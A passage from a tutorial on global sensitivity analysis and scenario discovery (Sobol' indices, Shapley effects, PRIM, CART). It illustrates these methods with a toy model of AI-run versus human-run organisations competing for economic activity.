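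Suppose a row of A has g = 0.12 and b = 0.08, so Y = 1, and the matching row of B has g = 0.05. Replacing g in A's row with 0.05 while keeping b = 0.08 gives Y = 0. The total-effect index of g is the average squared difference in Y between such pairs, divided by twice the variance of Y. In the worked example, redrawing g changes Y in a third of the pairs, so the index is (1/3)/(2 × 1/4) = 2/3, which matches the exact answer.

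The scheme needs N runs for each of A, B, and one mixed table per input, or N(k + 2) in all. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019), which applies the scheme to a formal model of society, gives at least N(2k + 1) runs for a direct approach and N(2k + 2) for Saltelli's scheme when it also estimates interactions between pairs. With N = 512, the four parameters of the two-type model need 3,072 runs, which a laptop can finish in moments. Rohr and Nardini's ten parameters needed 6,144 runs, and in a simulation that involves chance, each run should be repeated with fresh random draws.

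With N = 512, an estimate of T_g in the worked example would usually fall within about 0.08 of the true 0.67. That is accurate enough to tell an important input from a negligible one, but not to rank two similar ones. Puy and colleagues recommend quasi-random sequences, which place each new point in a gap left by earlier ones, as the safest default when a model's behaviour is unknown.

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) compares estimates for a ten-parameter model of how metals bear stress. One parameter alone accounted for about 70% of the variance. A fast estimation method based on Fourier analysis was unreliable with 1,000 runs and almost certainly accurate with two million. Fitting a surrogate, a fast-running statistical approximation of the model, to only 1,000 runs and sampling the surrogate instead matched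 the accurate values. The surrogate remained more accurate than the Fourier method until the number of runs reached tens of thousands.

### Measures that compare whole distributions

Variance summarises an output well when its values cluster around the mean. In the two-type model, however, the human share is often near either 0 or 100% after a long time, so the mean of 50% describes a society that almost never occurs. Puy and colleagues acknowledge that variance may be a poor proxy for uncertainty when outputs are skewed or have several peaks.

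The delta measure, which Emanuele Borgonovo introduced in 2007, compares distributions. The modeller fixes one input, finds the new distribution of the output, and measures the area between the new density curve and the original one. Delta is half that area, averaged over all the values the input could take. It is 0 if the input does not affect the output's distribution and cannot exceed 1.

PAWN, a method from Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener, compares cumulative distributions, which give the probability that the output is at or below each value. The modeller plots the output's distribution with all inputs varying, then plots it again with one input fixed at each of several values. For each fixed value, the modeller records the largest vertical distance between the new curve and the original, then summarises those distances with a statistic such as the median or the maximum.

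In the worked example, fixing g changes the probability that AI-run organisations win from 1/2 to u, so the distance is |u − 1/2|. The average distance, 1/4, is the delta measure for g. The PAWN index is also 1/4 if the modeller summarises the distances by their median, but 1/2 if by their maximum. A reader can't interpret a PAWN value without knowing which statistic produced it, and neither number is a share of a total. These measures add little for a yes-or-no output, because a single probability fixes its distribution. They are more useful for an output such as the human share after 100 years.

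### Shapley effects for correlated inputs

The Sobol' decomposition assumes that inputs vary independently. But in a society where AI advances quickly, people might also lose the habit of paying for human control, so g would tend to be high where b is low.

Suppose g and b are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, and the output is the gap g − b. The formulas then give each input a first-order index of 0.75 and a total-effect index of 0.25, but an input's total effect can't sensibly be smaller than its effect alone. The correlation raises the first-order index because learning g also reveals something about b, and it lowers the total-effect index because fixing b leaves g less room to vary.

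Shapley effects restore a consistent division. Lloyd Shapley devised the underlying formula in game theory to share a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are inputs, and the value of a group u of inputs is the share of variance that knowing all of them would explain, val(u) = V(E[Y | X_u]) / V(Y). The effect of input i, with p inputs in total, is

Sh_i = (1/p) Σ [val(u ∪ i) − val(u)] / C(p − 1, |u|)

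The sum covers every group u that leaves out i, |u| is the number of inputs in the group, and C(p − 1, |u|) is the number of groups of that size. This is equivalent to adding the inputs one by one in every possible order and averaging what input i adds. In the correlated example, g adds 0.75 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.5, and so is that of b. The effects always add up to 1.

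In the earlier yes-or-no example, where g and b were independent, each would also get a Shapley effect of 1/2, which is its own third plus half of the shared third. Francom and Nachtsheim note that when inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total-effect indices.

Shapley effects take a lot of computation, because ten inputs form 1,024 groups. They can also attribute variance to an input that does not appear in the model's equations. If the output were g alone, an unused variable with a correlation of 0.5 with g would still receive an eighth of the variance. This result is useful for choosing what to measure but misleading for understanding the mechanism.

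### Choosing a method

Francom and Nachtsheim advise modellers to consider first how many times they can run the model, then whether the inputs are independent, and finally what they want to learn. Here k is the number of inputs, r is the number of Morris paths and N is the sample size.

| Method | Runs | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2k + 1 | The model is linear, or the aim is a quick search for fragility | Misses combinations |
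| Morris | r(k + 1) | Many inputs and a slow model | Confuses interaction with curvature |
| Latin hypercube with rank correlation | N | The output rises or falls steadily with each input and the direction matters | Misses U-shaped effects |
| Sobol' | N(k + 2) | Independent inputs that may interact | Needs many runs and relies on variance |
| Delta, PAWN | N, often large | Skewed or two-peaked outputs | Values are hard to interpret |
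| Shapley | Large, or a surrogate | Correlated inputs | Credits inputs the model does not use |

The two-type model runs fast enough to use any of these methods. A sensible plan would be to draw scatterplots from a Latin hypercube sample, then compute Sobol' indices, and then Shapley effects if there is evidence that g and b are correlated.

### How often published analyses fall short

The 2019 review measured how far practice lags behind these methods. Its reviewers searched Scopus for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and found about 6,000. They took the twenty most-cited in each of 19 fields, read 324 papers, and kept 280 after dropping those with no real analysis. Of the 280, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% used global sensitivity analysis, and in 25% the sensitivity analysis was unclear or missing. Only 7% of the papers used a clearly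 linear model, the kind for which varying one input at a time is adequate.

People quote different figures from the review. The abstract reports that 42% of highly cited papers fail to explore the space of inputs properly, while the conclusion gives "up to 65%" and "over 20%". The 2017 preprint shows how the last two were calculated. Of 280 papers, the reviewers found 57 that varied one input at a time in a nonlinear model, and 125 in which the method or the model's linearity was unclear. The 57 make up 20% of all the papers, or 37% of the 155 clear ones. Counting the unclear papers as flawed too gives 65%.

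That is a defensible standard for reporting, since readers can't trust an analysis that a paper doesn't describe. But failing it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the papers reached wrong conclusions, and even the 57 may have been right by luck. The word "false" in the title is stronger than the count supports. Some of the reviewers had also developed methods that compete with the ones they were judging. However, they accepted almost any simultaneous variation as global, even a random sample followed by scatterplots, and they chose influential papers, which they expected to be better than average.

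The use of global methods differed widely between fields. More than 70% of papers in immunology and microbiology used them, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. In economics and finance, five of the 18 papers used global methods and eight varied one input at a time. In the social sciences, ten of the 21 papers used global methods and five varied one input at a time. These samples are too small to rank the two fields.

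A later survey of a single field found a much lower rate of global analysis. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 articles on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay or change an investment. One-at-a-time analysis appeared in 66% of them, two-at-a-time in 22%, and global analysis in only four papers. Two-thirds of the papers tested between two and five inputs. The field as a whole probably does worse, because all 131 papers mentioned sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords, and most papers on real options do not. The survey can't show whether practice has improved since 2019, because it covers a different set of papers.

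Some modelers test one input at a time partly because they lack training and partly because it is convenient. Saltelli and colleagues also cite Leamer's suggestion that modelers may avoid an honest analysis because it could produce a wider range of results than the client wants. A forecast of human decline that ranged from 0 to 100% would be hard to publish, which gives its author a similar motive.

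### Limits of the indices

Every sensitivity index depends on the ranges the modeller chose. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, used the mathematics of epidemics to model how AI-generated text might contaminate the training data of later AI models. In the model, contamination spreads if a number called R0 exceeds 1. Wang varied six parameters over assumed ranges in 7,168 runs, and R0 exceeded 1 in 98.2% of them. The rate at which people detect and remove synthetic data had the largest total-effect index (0.324), followed by the rate at which data become contaminated (0.280). The rate at which models become contaminated came fourth (0.204).

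The formula for R0 contains the product of the two contamination rates, so swapping their values leaves R0 unchanged. Apart from sampling error, the difference between their sensitivity indices, 0.280 and 0.204, can only come from the ranges Wang gave them. Wang acknowledges that the ranking reflects the formula and the assumed ranges and is not an empirical measurement. A large index also doesn't show that an input is the best target for policy, since the index can be large just because nobody knows the input's value.

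The choice of ranges can change the sensitivity indices. Suppose the modeller keeps the two-type model's equation and question but replaces the worked example's ranges with those from the one-at-a-time test, within 70% of 0.15 and 0.03. The first-order indices then fall from 1/3 to 0.09 for g and 0.02 for b, and the total-effect indices rise from 2/3 to 0.98 for g and 0.91 for b.

Those figures also show why variance is a poor summary of a yes-or-no outcome. When one answer is rare, almost all the variance comes from unusual combinations of inputs, so every input involved gets a total-effect index near 1 and the ranking conveys very little. The variance p(1 − p) is also the same whether disaster has a 2% or a 98% chance, and an index can't show whether a high value of its input makes disaster more likely. The estimates are poor too, because with N = 512 only about one row of table A would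 have human-run organisations winning.

Monte Carlo filtering, which Kozlova and Yeomans recommend for outputs of this kind, shows the direction of each input's effect. The modeller runs a large random sample, splits the runs into two groups by outcome, and compares the inputs between the groups. In the worked example, the median value of g is about 0.14 in the runs that AI-run organisations win and about 0.06 in the others. The method still needs enough runs with the rarer outcome.

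None of these methods tests the form of the model. In the worked example, k and m were fixed at zero, so the indices account for all the variance in who wins without showing whether k or m matters. Adding m would not make the indices useful for testing the zero claim. If m can be anywhere between 0 and 1%, a random sample will never include m = 0 exactly, so the claim fails in every run. The output is then constant, its variance is zero, and the Sobol' formulas divide by zero. The modeller learns more from that failure than from any index, but only after thinking to include m.

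## Sensitivity analysis of agent-based simulations

The agents in a simulation meet, move or copy one another partly at random, so some of the variance in its output comes from chance. The Sobol' formulas divide the output variance among the inputs and do not account for this randomness.

Social simulations can have dozens of parameters and take minutes or hours to run, and they produce a history or a map that the modeller has to reduce to a few numbers. According to *The Use of Surrogate Models*, a paper on faster ways to analyse such simulations, most studies with agent-based models include no systematic sensitivity analysis. A workable order is to choose the output measures, find out how many repeat runs each setting needs, screen out the parameters that hardly matter, and then divide the output variance among those that remain.

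### Outputs with two peaks

In the earlier example, where 10 of 100 organisations are human-run at the start, every run ends with either all 100 human-run or none. About 15% of runs end with all of them human-run, so the average final human share is about 15%, although no run ends with that share.

In the two-type equation with k at zero, a gap g − b of 2% a year and re-entry m of 0.3%, the human share also settles at 15%, but it does so in every run. A table of averages would show the same number for both models, although people lose everything in 85 out of 100 societies in the first. The ten-percent claim (the human share ends below 10%) is true in 85% of the first model's runs and in none of the second's.

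The modeller can avoid this by scoring each run 1 when the human share ends below 10% and 0 otherwise, since the average is then a probability. A histogram of the final shares needs no extra runs and would reveal any other peaks. Measuring sensitivity at several dates also helps, since a parameter that matters early may not matter later. *Integrating Global Sensitivity Approaches to Deconstruct Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities* (Magliocca, McConnell and Walls, 2018) separates the sensitivities of a spatial simulation by place as well as by time.

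### How many repeat runs

Ten runs per setting is a common choice, but it is far too few for the example of the 100 organisations. There is about a one in five chance that none of the ten runs ends in a human win, in which case the modeller would report that AI-run organisations always take over. The error in an estimated probability p after n runs is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), so estimating the 15% probability of a human win to within five percentage points (with 95% confidence) takes about 200 runs, and to within two points about 1,200. Rare disasters require even more runs, since the true probability of a disaster could still be as high as 3% after 100 runs without one.

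For outputs that aren't yes-or-no, many modellers track the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and stop adding runs when it levels off. Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, ran one simulation 10,000 times at its default settings and found that the coefficient had largely settled after a few hundred runs. This check covers only the settings tested, and settings near a threshold need more runs.

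In statistical model checking, a technique from computer science, the modeller states how narrow the confidence interval should be, and the software keeps running the simulation until the interval is that narrow. The modeller therefore doesn't have to judge by eye when a curve has gone flat. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, connected MultiVeStA, a tool of this kind, to Mesa, a popular Python library for agent-based models.

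### Separating chance from parameters

Write θ for a full setting of the parameters. The variance of an output Y splits exactly into two parts:

V(Y) = E[V(Y | θ)] + V(E[Y | θ])

The variance in an agent-based simulation's output has two parts. The variance between repeat runs at the same parameter setting, averaged over settings, comes from chance. The variance of the average result across settings comes from the parameters.

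Suppose the human side's advantage among the 100 organisations is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and let Y be 1 if the human side wins and 0 otherwise. The human side wins 15% of the time in the first case and 39% in the second. The total variance of Y is about 0.197. Chance accounts for 0.183 of this (93%) and the advantage for 0.014 (7%). Yet the larger advantage makes a human win more than twice as likely, so a parameter that explains little of the variance can still matter a great deal.

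Randomness can also distort the Sobol' indices. The estimate of a total-effect index compares pairs of runs that differ in one input. If each run has fresh random draws, the two outputs differ by chance even when the input has no effect, and the formula attributes that difference to the input. In this example, a parameter with no effect would get a total-effect index of about 0.93. Averaging 50 runs at each setting lowers this to 0.20 but takes fifty times the computation. Using the same random numbers for both runs of a pair removes the error for a parameter with no effect. For other parameters it removes only part of the error, because the two simulations stop matching as soon as a changed parameter alters how many random numbers the agents use.

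Repeating each run multiplies the computation needed for the later analysis, so screening with Morris's method comes first. Repeats still matter during screening, because random variation between runs can be mistaken for a parameter's effect.

### Three methods on one simulation

Ten Broeke and colleagues compared three sensitivity analysis methods on a simulation of agents that harvest a renewable resource on a grid. The agents spend energy to move and harvest, reproduce when they have plenty, and die when they run out. The model has 15 parameters, and the output was the number of agents, averaged over steps 500 to 1,000 because a pilot of 1,000 runs had mostly settled by step 500. The population was still evolving slowly, since agents inherit their parents' tendencies, and the comparison leaves that out.

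The first method varied one parameter at a time across its whole range, with ten runs at each of 11 values and the other parameters at their defaults. These 1,650 runs showed that 11 of the 15 parameters have a tipping point at which the population dies out. They also suggested how extinction happens. When the resource doesn't spread between cells, exhausted cells never refill and the agents starve. When it spreads too fast, the population swings more and more widely until it reaches zero. At a diffusion rate of 0.15, some runs ended in extinction and others with around 100 agents, under identical settings.

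For the second method, ten Broeke and colleagues fitted regressions to 1,000 random settings with five runs each. A straight-line formula explained less than half of the variance, and a formula with 606 coefficients explained only 70%. A few population booms were part of the problem, as 14 of the 1,000 settings accounted for a quarter of the variance and 61 for half. Any method based on variance would mostly describe those booms. The researchers had also cut the upper limit on the initial number of agents from 1,000 to 400, because with the higher limit almost 90% of the runs ended in extinction, leaving too few to analyse.

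The Sobol' analysis took 17,000 runs. The first-order indices added up to 0.46, so more than half of the variance came from interactions, which the sweep had missed. But many confidence intervals were wide, and some included negative values, which make no sense for a share of variance. The sweep had shown that the cost of harvesting both kills populations and shrinks the surviving ones, but the Sobol' index could show only that it was influential.

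Near the diffusion threshold, chance alone determined whether a population survived. Chance accounted for only 0.88% of the variance in the regression sample, but that figure is an average over very wide parameter ranges, so it does not justify ignoring chance near the threshold.

Ten Broeke and colleagues recommend starting with a sweep, whereas Saltelli and others advise using Sobol' indices. Starting with a sweep seems right, because it can show thresholds that a variance can't. However, the evidence comes from a single simulation, which its developers built as a test case containing all the properties that complicate sensitivity analysis, according to its entry in the CoMSES online model library, *A spatial model of resource-consumer dynamics*. *One size does not fit all* (2020) proposes choosing the method by the model's purpose, and under that rule a Sobol' analysis could still be the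 right choice for a simulation whose outputs cluster around a single value.

A sweep from one baseline can miss interactions between parameters, as in the last section, where changing g or b alone left the result intact but changing both reversed it. Sweeps from many baselines can reveal such interactions when each is drawn as a separate line, in what is called an individual conditional expectation plot. If the lines jump at different places, the threshold depends on the other parameters. *Sensitivity analysis* presents a protocol that adapts these plots to simulations with random output, and tests it on the Garbage Can Model of how organisations make decisions.

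### Surrogates

A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. To train one, the modeller runs the simulation at several hundred or a few thousand well-spread settings, fits a flexible formula to the results, and checks the formula's predictions against runs not used in the fitting. If the errors are too large, the modeller adds runs where the surrogate is least accurate and fits it again.

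Three kinds of surrogate model are common. A Gaussian process, also known as Kriging, predicts the output at a new setting as a weighted average of known results, usually giving nearby ones the most weight, and estimates the error of each prediction. It slows down as the training set grows, because fitting it involves inverting a matrix with a row for every run. A polynomial chaos expansion is a sum of polynomials chosen to match the distributions of the inputs, and its coefficients give the Sobol' indices without further sampling. A neural network can fit more complicated shapes but usually needs more training runs and may memorise them. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (Norton, Bergman and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes a neural network that replaced an infectious-disease simulation and took the same time to run however many agents the original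 had.

A surrogate can save a lot of computing time. If a simulation takes one minute, the 6,144 runs of a ten-parameter Sobol' analysis take more than four days, whereas 1,000 training runs take 17 hours and the surrogate then produces results almost instantly. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, warn that the surrogate adds its own uncertainty and assumptions. A sensitivity index computed from a surrogate describes the surrogate rather than the simulation, so a paper should report the surrogate's prediction error next to the index.

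Surrogates tend to go wrong at thresholds. Many statistical surrogates assume smooth behaviour, as Norton and colleagues note, and tipping points violate that assumption. In the two-type model with k and m at zero and g at 5%, the final human share jumps from 0 to 100% where b passes 5%. The best-fitting cubic curve for b between 0 and 10% puts the share at 36% when b is 4.5%, 64% when b is 5.5%, and 111% when b is a little over 8%. Anyone relying on the cubic would see a gradual transition, with no sign that the model has only two outcomes.

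*The Use of Surrogate Models*, a follow-up to the ten Broeke comparison from the same group, gets around this by fitting two surrogates. The first predicts whether a run ends in extinction, and the second predicts population size for the surviving runs only. In the harvesting simulation, the population survived in only 243 of 1,000 test settings. With 4,100 training settings, the sensitivity indices for survival and population size were clearly different. The agents' mortality coefficient strongly affected survival but barely affected size, while the resource's growth rate had the largest effect on size and much less on survival.

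The same happened in a simulation of the Philippine tuna fishery. The parameters governing the entry of new fishing companies were among the most important for whether the fishery survived 50 years, but they had little effect on its profit if it survived. The price of skipjack tuna had a large effect on profit but little effect on survival. So the parameter to measure in a model of delegation depends on whether we want to know if people keep any influence or how much they keep.

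Surrogates and indices usually assume that every parameter exists in every run. Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, studied a farming simulation where this is false. A farm that fertilises twice, for example, has no dose for a third application. A delegation model would have the same structure, since an organisation has a rate of reviewing an AI system's decisions only if it has delegated some. Modellers usually fill such gaps with default values, and Pianet and colleagues argue that this masks the influence of the earlier choice. Their method preserves the tree of decisions and corrects for how often each parameter is active, so a rarely active parameter can still rank high.

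### Sorting runs by pattern

A modeller can identify the kinds of run a model produces and which parameters lead to each, instead of reducing each run to one number. Rohr and Nardini's SSRCA pipeline (Simulate, Summarize, Reduce, Cluster, Analyze), published in 2025, does this for their simulated tumour.

They ran each of their 5,445 parameter combinations ten times, for 54,450 runs in all. They summarised each run as a list of 964 numbers, the counts of four kinds of cell at every hour over ten days. Principal components analysis reduced each list to three numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the runs into four groups. The group that develops the largest core of dead cells also develops it earliest. They then tested whether each parameter's values differed between the groups, and found differences for four parameters: the nutrient level at which cells stop dividing, the level at which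 they die, and two that set how sharply those responses switch on. A Sobol' analysis ranked the same four highest, with total-effect indices of 0.77, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.07. The other six had indices of 0.03 or less.

The agreement is more reassuring about the ranking than about the four patterns. The algorithm returns as many groups as the user requests, and four or five worked about equally well here. Rohr and Nardini found that repeat runs from the same setting landed in the same group in more than 99% of cases. That shows that chance matters little in this simulation, but not that the groups are distinct kinds of outcome, because a smooth continuum cut into four would pass the same test. When Rohr and Nardini summarised the runs by where the living cells ended up, a fifth parameter counted as sensitive. The pipeline can't yet rank the parameters it flags.

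In *Emergent poverty traps and inequality at multiple levels impedes social mobility*, Dupont and Roy (2024) sorted runs of a social simulation. Its 1,225 agents start with similar wealth and belong to communities in a social network where agents of similar wealth are more likely to be connected. Each agent divides its capital between a safe asset and risky community projects. A project goes ahead only if the pooled money reaches a set fraction of the contributors' initial wealth. Otherwise, they lose what they invested.

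Dupont and Roy drew parameter settings from a Sobol' sample, ran the model several times at each setting, and classified the runs by how wealth developed. They found three regimes: everybody sinks into extreme poverty, everybody prospers, or some agents or communities escape poverty while others stay poor. They used a diffusion map to find the parameter regions that produce each regime. The map places two runs close together when a chain of small differences links them, so it can follow curved patterns that principal components flatten. The importance of the parameters changed over time and differed between individuals, communities and the whole population.

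The regimes mattered most for policy. Interventions could not lift agents out of poverty in the first regime, but large enough interventions helped in the divided regime. Averaging over all the runs would have made the policy look moderately useful, which is wrong for both regimes. Dupont and Roy present their theoretical model as a sandbox for comparing interventions, so the result is more a reason to look for regimes in other models than a finding about actual poverty.

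### Agents that are language models

Some recent simulations use a large language model to make the agents' decisions. This adds two inputs, the wording of the prompt and the choice of language model, and neither has a numerical range. The nearest equivalent to a justified range is a list of prompts that different competent modellers might have written. The modeller can run every prompt with every language model, repeat each combination, and split the variance as before.

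Prompts need this treatment more than ordinary parameters do, because their effects don't average out across agents. If 320 agents each make an independent fifty-fifty choice, the share choosing yes typically varies by about three percentage points between runs, and with 32,000 agents by about 0.3. If all the agents use the same language model, rewording the prompt so that the model's chance of answering yes rises from 50% to 60% raises the expected share by ten points, however many agents there are.

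Blando and colleagues ran the segregation model on a 20-by-20 grid with only one agent using a language model to judge which neighbours resembled it, while the others followed the usual rule. They used versions of Qwen3.5 small enough to run on a laptop, so no outside provider could change them midway. Some of the smaller versions misclassified neighbours, called the wrong software function or became unusable when they had to judge several neighbours in a row. The larger ones passed these checks. In the full simulation, statistical model checking detected no change in the share of satisfied agents over time, but the runs became much slower.

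One agent among about 320 could hardly have changed that share, however badly it judged. The task also had a correct answer, so a competent language model reproduces the rule it replaces. The interesting uses have no correct answer, such as simulating whether a manager would hand a decision to an AI system, and there the prompt could matter a great deal. Testing its effect thoroughly takes a lot of computation, since a Sobol' analysis with 6,144 runs of 320 such agents over 100 steps would need almost 200 million calls to the language model, before any repeats.

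## Finding the conditions under which a conclusion holds

Sensitivity indices depend on how likely the modeller thinks each input value is. Nobody can defend such a judgement about the growth advantage of AI-run organisations over the next fifty years. The modeller can still work out which input values lead to which outcomes, and let readers decide which values are realistic.

This predicament is usually called deep uncertainty. According to ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, people face it when they disagree about how a system works and which outcomes matter most, and don't know the key probabilities. Delegation to AI involves all three. Even measuring g and b exactly would not settle whether the human share of activity is the right outcome to worry about.

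### Exploration instead of prediction

Steven Bankes, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, used the term "exploratory modelling" for the alternative to prediction. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, illustrated the need for it with a fictional example in which the American Joint Chiefs commission a combat simulation that includes everything. The simulation grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, so analysts can run only a few cases. Nobody can explain the results, and the project eventually fails because it is too large and complex.

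Simulations of nuclear explosions are also enormous, but they work well because physicists can check them against experiments. A model of combat in a third world war can't be tested this way. Where no such check exists, Bankes treats each run as an experiment on the model, which shows that if we assume X, then Y follows. Sensitivity analysis then becomes the main result, and the aim is to find conclusions that hold in every plausible case, or at least arguments that hold in the least favourable one.

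Bankes developed the idea further in a journal article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). One worry is that a modeller who predicts nothing can never be wrong. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) proposes judging the research strategy (the set of models studied, how it is sampled, and the logic of the argument) instead of the individual model. This is a weaker check than testing a forecast, but critics can at least apply it.

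### Scenario discovery

In the early 2000s, researchers at RAND developed a routine for exploring models, called scenario discovery. The analyst samples all the uncertain inputs over wide ranges, for instance with a Latin hypercube, and runs the model for each combination. The analyst then marks the runs of interest, usually those in which an output crosses a threshold, and an algorithm searches for simple limits on the inputs that separate the marked runs from the others.

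Ordinary scenario planning works in the opposite direction. For GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, British government scientists picked six critical uncertainties and used research and expert judgement to combine them into five narratives about the future of AI. Narratives can include events that no model represents, but the people writing them decide in advance which futures to consider.

A set of limits on the inputs is called a box, and analysts judge a box by two numbers:

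coverage = runs of interest inside the box / all runs of interest

density = runs of interest inside the box / all runs inside the box

In the two-type model with k and m at zero and g and b each uniform between 0 and 0.2, the runs of interest are those in which AI-run organisations take all activity. This happens when g exceeds b, in 50% of runs. In the box "g above 0.10", g averages 0.15, so b is lower than g in 0.15/0.2 = 75% of cases, which is the box's density. The box contains half of all runs, so the runs of interest inside it make up 37.5% of all runs, and its coverage is 37.5/50 = 75%. Adding the limit "b below 0.10" raises density to 100%, because g then always exceeds b, but lowers coverage to 50%.

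### The patient rule induction method

Most analysts find boxes with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box that holds every run. At each step it tries removing a thin slice of runs with the lowest or highest values of each input, and it keeps the removal that raises the density most.

Suppose each peel removes 10% of the remaining runs. In the example, AI-run organisations win only 5% of the runs with the lowest values of g (below 0.02), so removing those runs raises density from 50% to 55%. Removing the runs with the highest values of b raises density by the same amount, while removing those with the highest values of g would lower it to 45%. The algorithm therefore alternates between trimming low g and trimming high b. After fourteen peels, the box contains the runs with g above 0.104 and b below 0.096.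 AI-run organisations win all of these runs, and the box's coverage is 46%.

Small peels make the method patient, because one bad cut does little harm. Peeling can still remove too much, so a second stage, called pasting, tries adding slices back. Here the lower limit on g could move from 0.104 to 0.096 without admitting any human wins, which would raise coverage to almost 50%. Analysts usually also set a minimum box size, so that the search can't end with only a handful of lucky runs. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) describe the same minimum-size rule for clinical data, where PRIM looks for groups of patients with outstanding outcomes.

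The analyst then chooses one of the boxes produced during peeling. Partway through, the box is close to "g above 0.05 and b below 0.15", with coverage of 88% and density of 78%. Both figures are higher than for "g above 0.10", but this box needs two conditions instead of one. Analysts use the number of restricted inputs as a rough measure of how easy a box is to understand, and ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four boxes with two or three restricted inputs each.

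Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objects that PRIM maximises only density and leaves the analyst to balance it against coverage and simplicity afterwards. He proposes searching for good trade-offs among all three from the start, though the resulting boxes are only slightly better than those from careful use of PRIM.

### Decision trees

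Classification and regression trees (CART) split the sample in two, then split each part again. Each cut is chosen to make the two resulting parts as pure as possible. The usual measure is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of runs in a part that are of interest.

In the example, CART first cuts at g = 0.10, though a cut at b = 0.10 would do equally well. It then cuts at about b = 0.137 where g is above 0.10 and at about b = 0.063 where g is below 0.10, and AI-run organisations win most runs below each of these second cuts. Together the two boxes have coverage and density of 87%, better than any single box of similar coverage, but the reader has to keep two rules in mind. CART needs less human judgement than PRIM, but it chooses each cut for its immediate gain, and with many inputs it tends to produce a long list of small boxes.

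### Why the share of runs is not a probability

If b ranges from 0 to 0.4 instead of 0 to 0.2 and everything else stays the same, half of the runs have b above 0.2, where humans always win. The share of runs that end with AI-run organisations in control therefore falls from 50% to 25%, although neither the equation nor the world has changed. A newspaper that reported a "50% chance of disempowerment" from the narrower sample would be treating a result of the modeller's chosen range as an estimate of the real risk.

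| Box | Coverage | Density | Density if b can reach 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g above 0.10 | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| g above 0.05 and b below 0.15 | 88% | 78% | 78% |
| g above 0.10 and b below 0.10 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The wider range halves the density of "g above 0.10" because that box puts no limit on b and so includes all the extra runs. The boxes with an upper limit on b keep their density. An analyst can therefore test a box by widening the ranges of the inputs it leaves unrestricted. If the density falls sharply, the box is missing a condition. Coverage stays the same here because every extra run is a human win, but narrowing the ranges would have changed it.

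### A published case

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert introduced the best-known form of scenario discovery in 2010, with a study of a proposal for renewable sources to supply 25% of American electricity and motor fuel by 2025. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for exploratory modelling, repeats the analysis on their data. Its results differ slightly from theirs because the software implements the PRIM algorithm differently.

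The data consist of 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs, and 89 runs are of interest. Peeling all the way produced a box in which every run was of interest (a density of 100%), but it held only 45 runs and restricted six inputs. The guide follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing an earlier box that restricts four inputs. This box contains 75% of the runs of interest (its coverage), and 77% of the runs in it are of interest. Its limits describe a future in which biomass is scarce, the fallback price of biomass is high, fuel made from plant cellulose is expensive, and customers' demand responds weakly to price. A search of the remaining runs found no second box that was good enough.

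PRIM chose the cellulose input again in nine out of ten random resamples of the data, but a significance test suggested that the limit on it could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The guide drops the limit, which leaves three restrictions with coverage of 76% and density of 72%. Dropping it is reasonable, but significance is an odd criterion here, because an analyst can usually make a real effect significant by running the model more often. On the same data, CART divided the runs into eight boxes, the best of which had coverage of 61% and density of 64%.

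### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, an analyst starts with a candidate policy, uses scenario discovery to find the conditions under which it fails, and then looks for alternatives that do better under those conditions. The box of conditions found this way describes the policy's weaknesses, as Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*. The method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions, according to Lempert (2025) in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

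An analyst might compare two policies in the two-type model, with k at zero and g and b each between 0 and 0.2. A subsidy adds 4 percentage points a year to b, and a re-entry programme raises m from zero to 1%. A policy counts as failing if the human share ends below 10%. The subsidy fails when g exceeds b by more than 4 points, which happens in 32% of runs. The re-entry programme fails when the gap exceeds 10 points, which happens in 12.5% of runs. All of the re-entry programme's failures have g above 0.10 and b below 0.10, so the analyst would look for something that helps in that region. Using both policies together cuts the failures to 4.5% of runs.

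Changing the ranges would change these percentages but not the ranking, because the subsidy also fails in every run where the re-entry programme fails. The ranking does depend on the threshold for failure. If failure means a final human share below one half, the re-entry programme fails whenever the gap exceeds 2 points, and the subsidy becomes the better policy. People who agree about every number in the model could therefore still disagree about the policy if they define failure differently.

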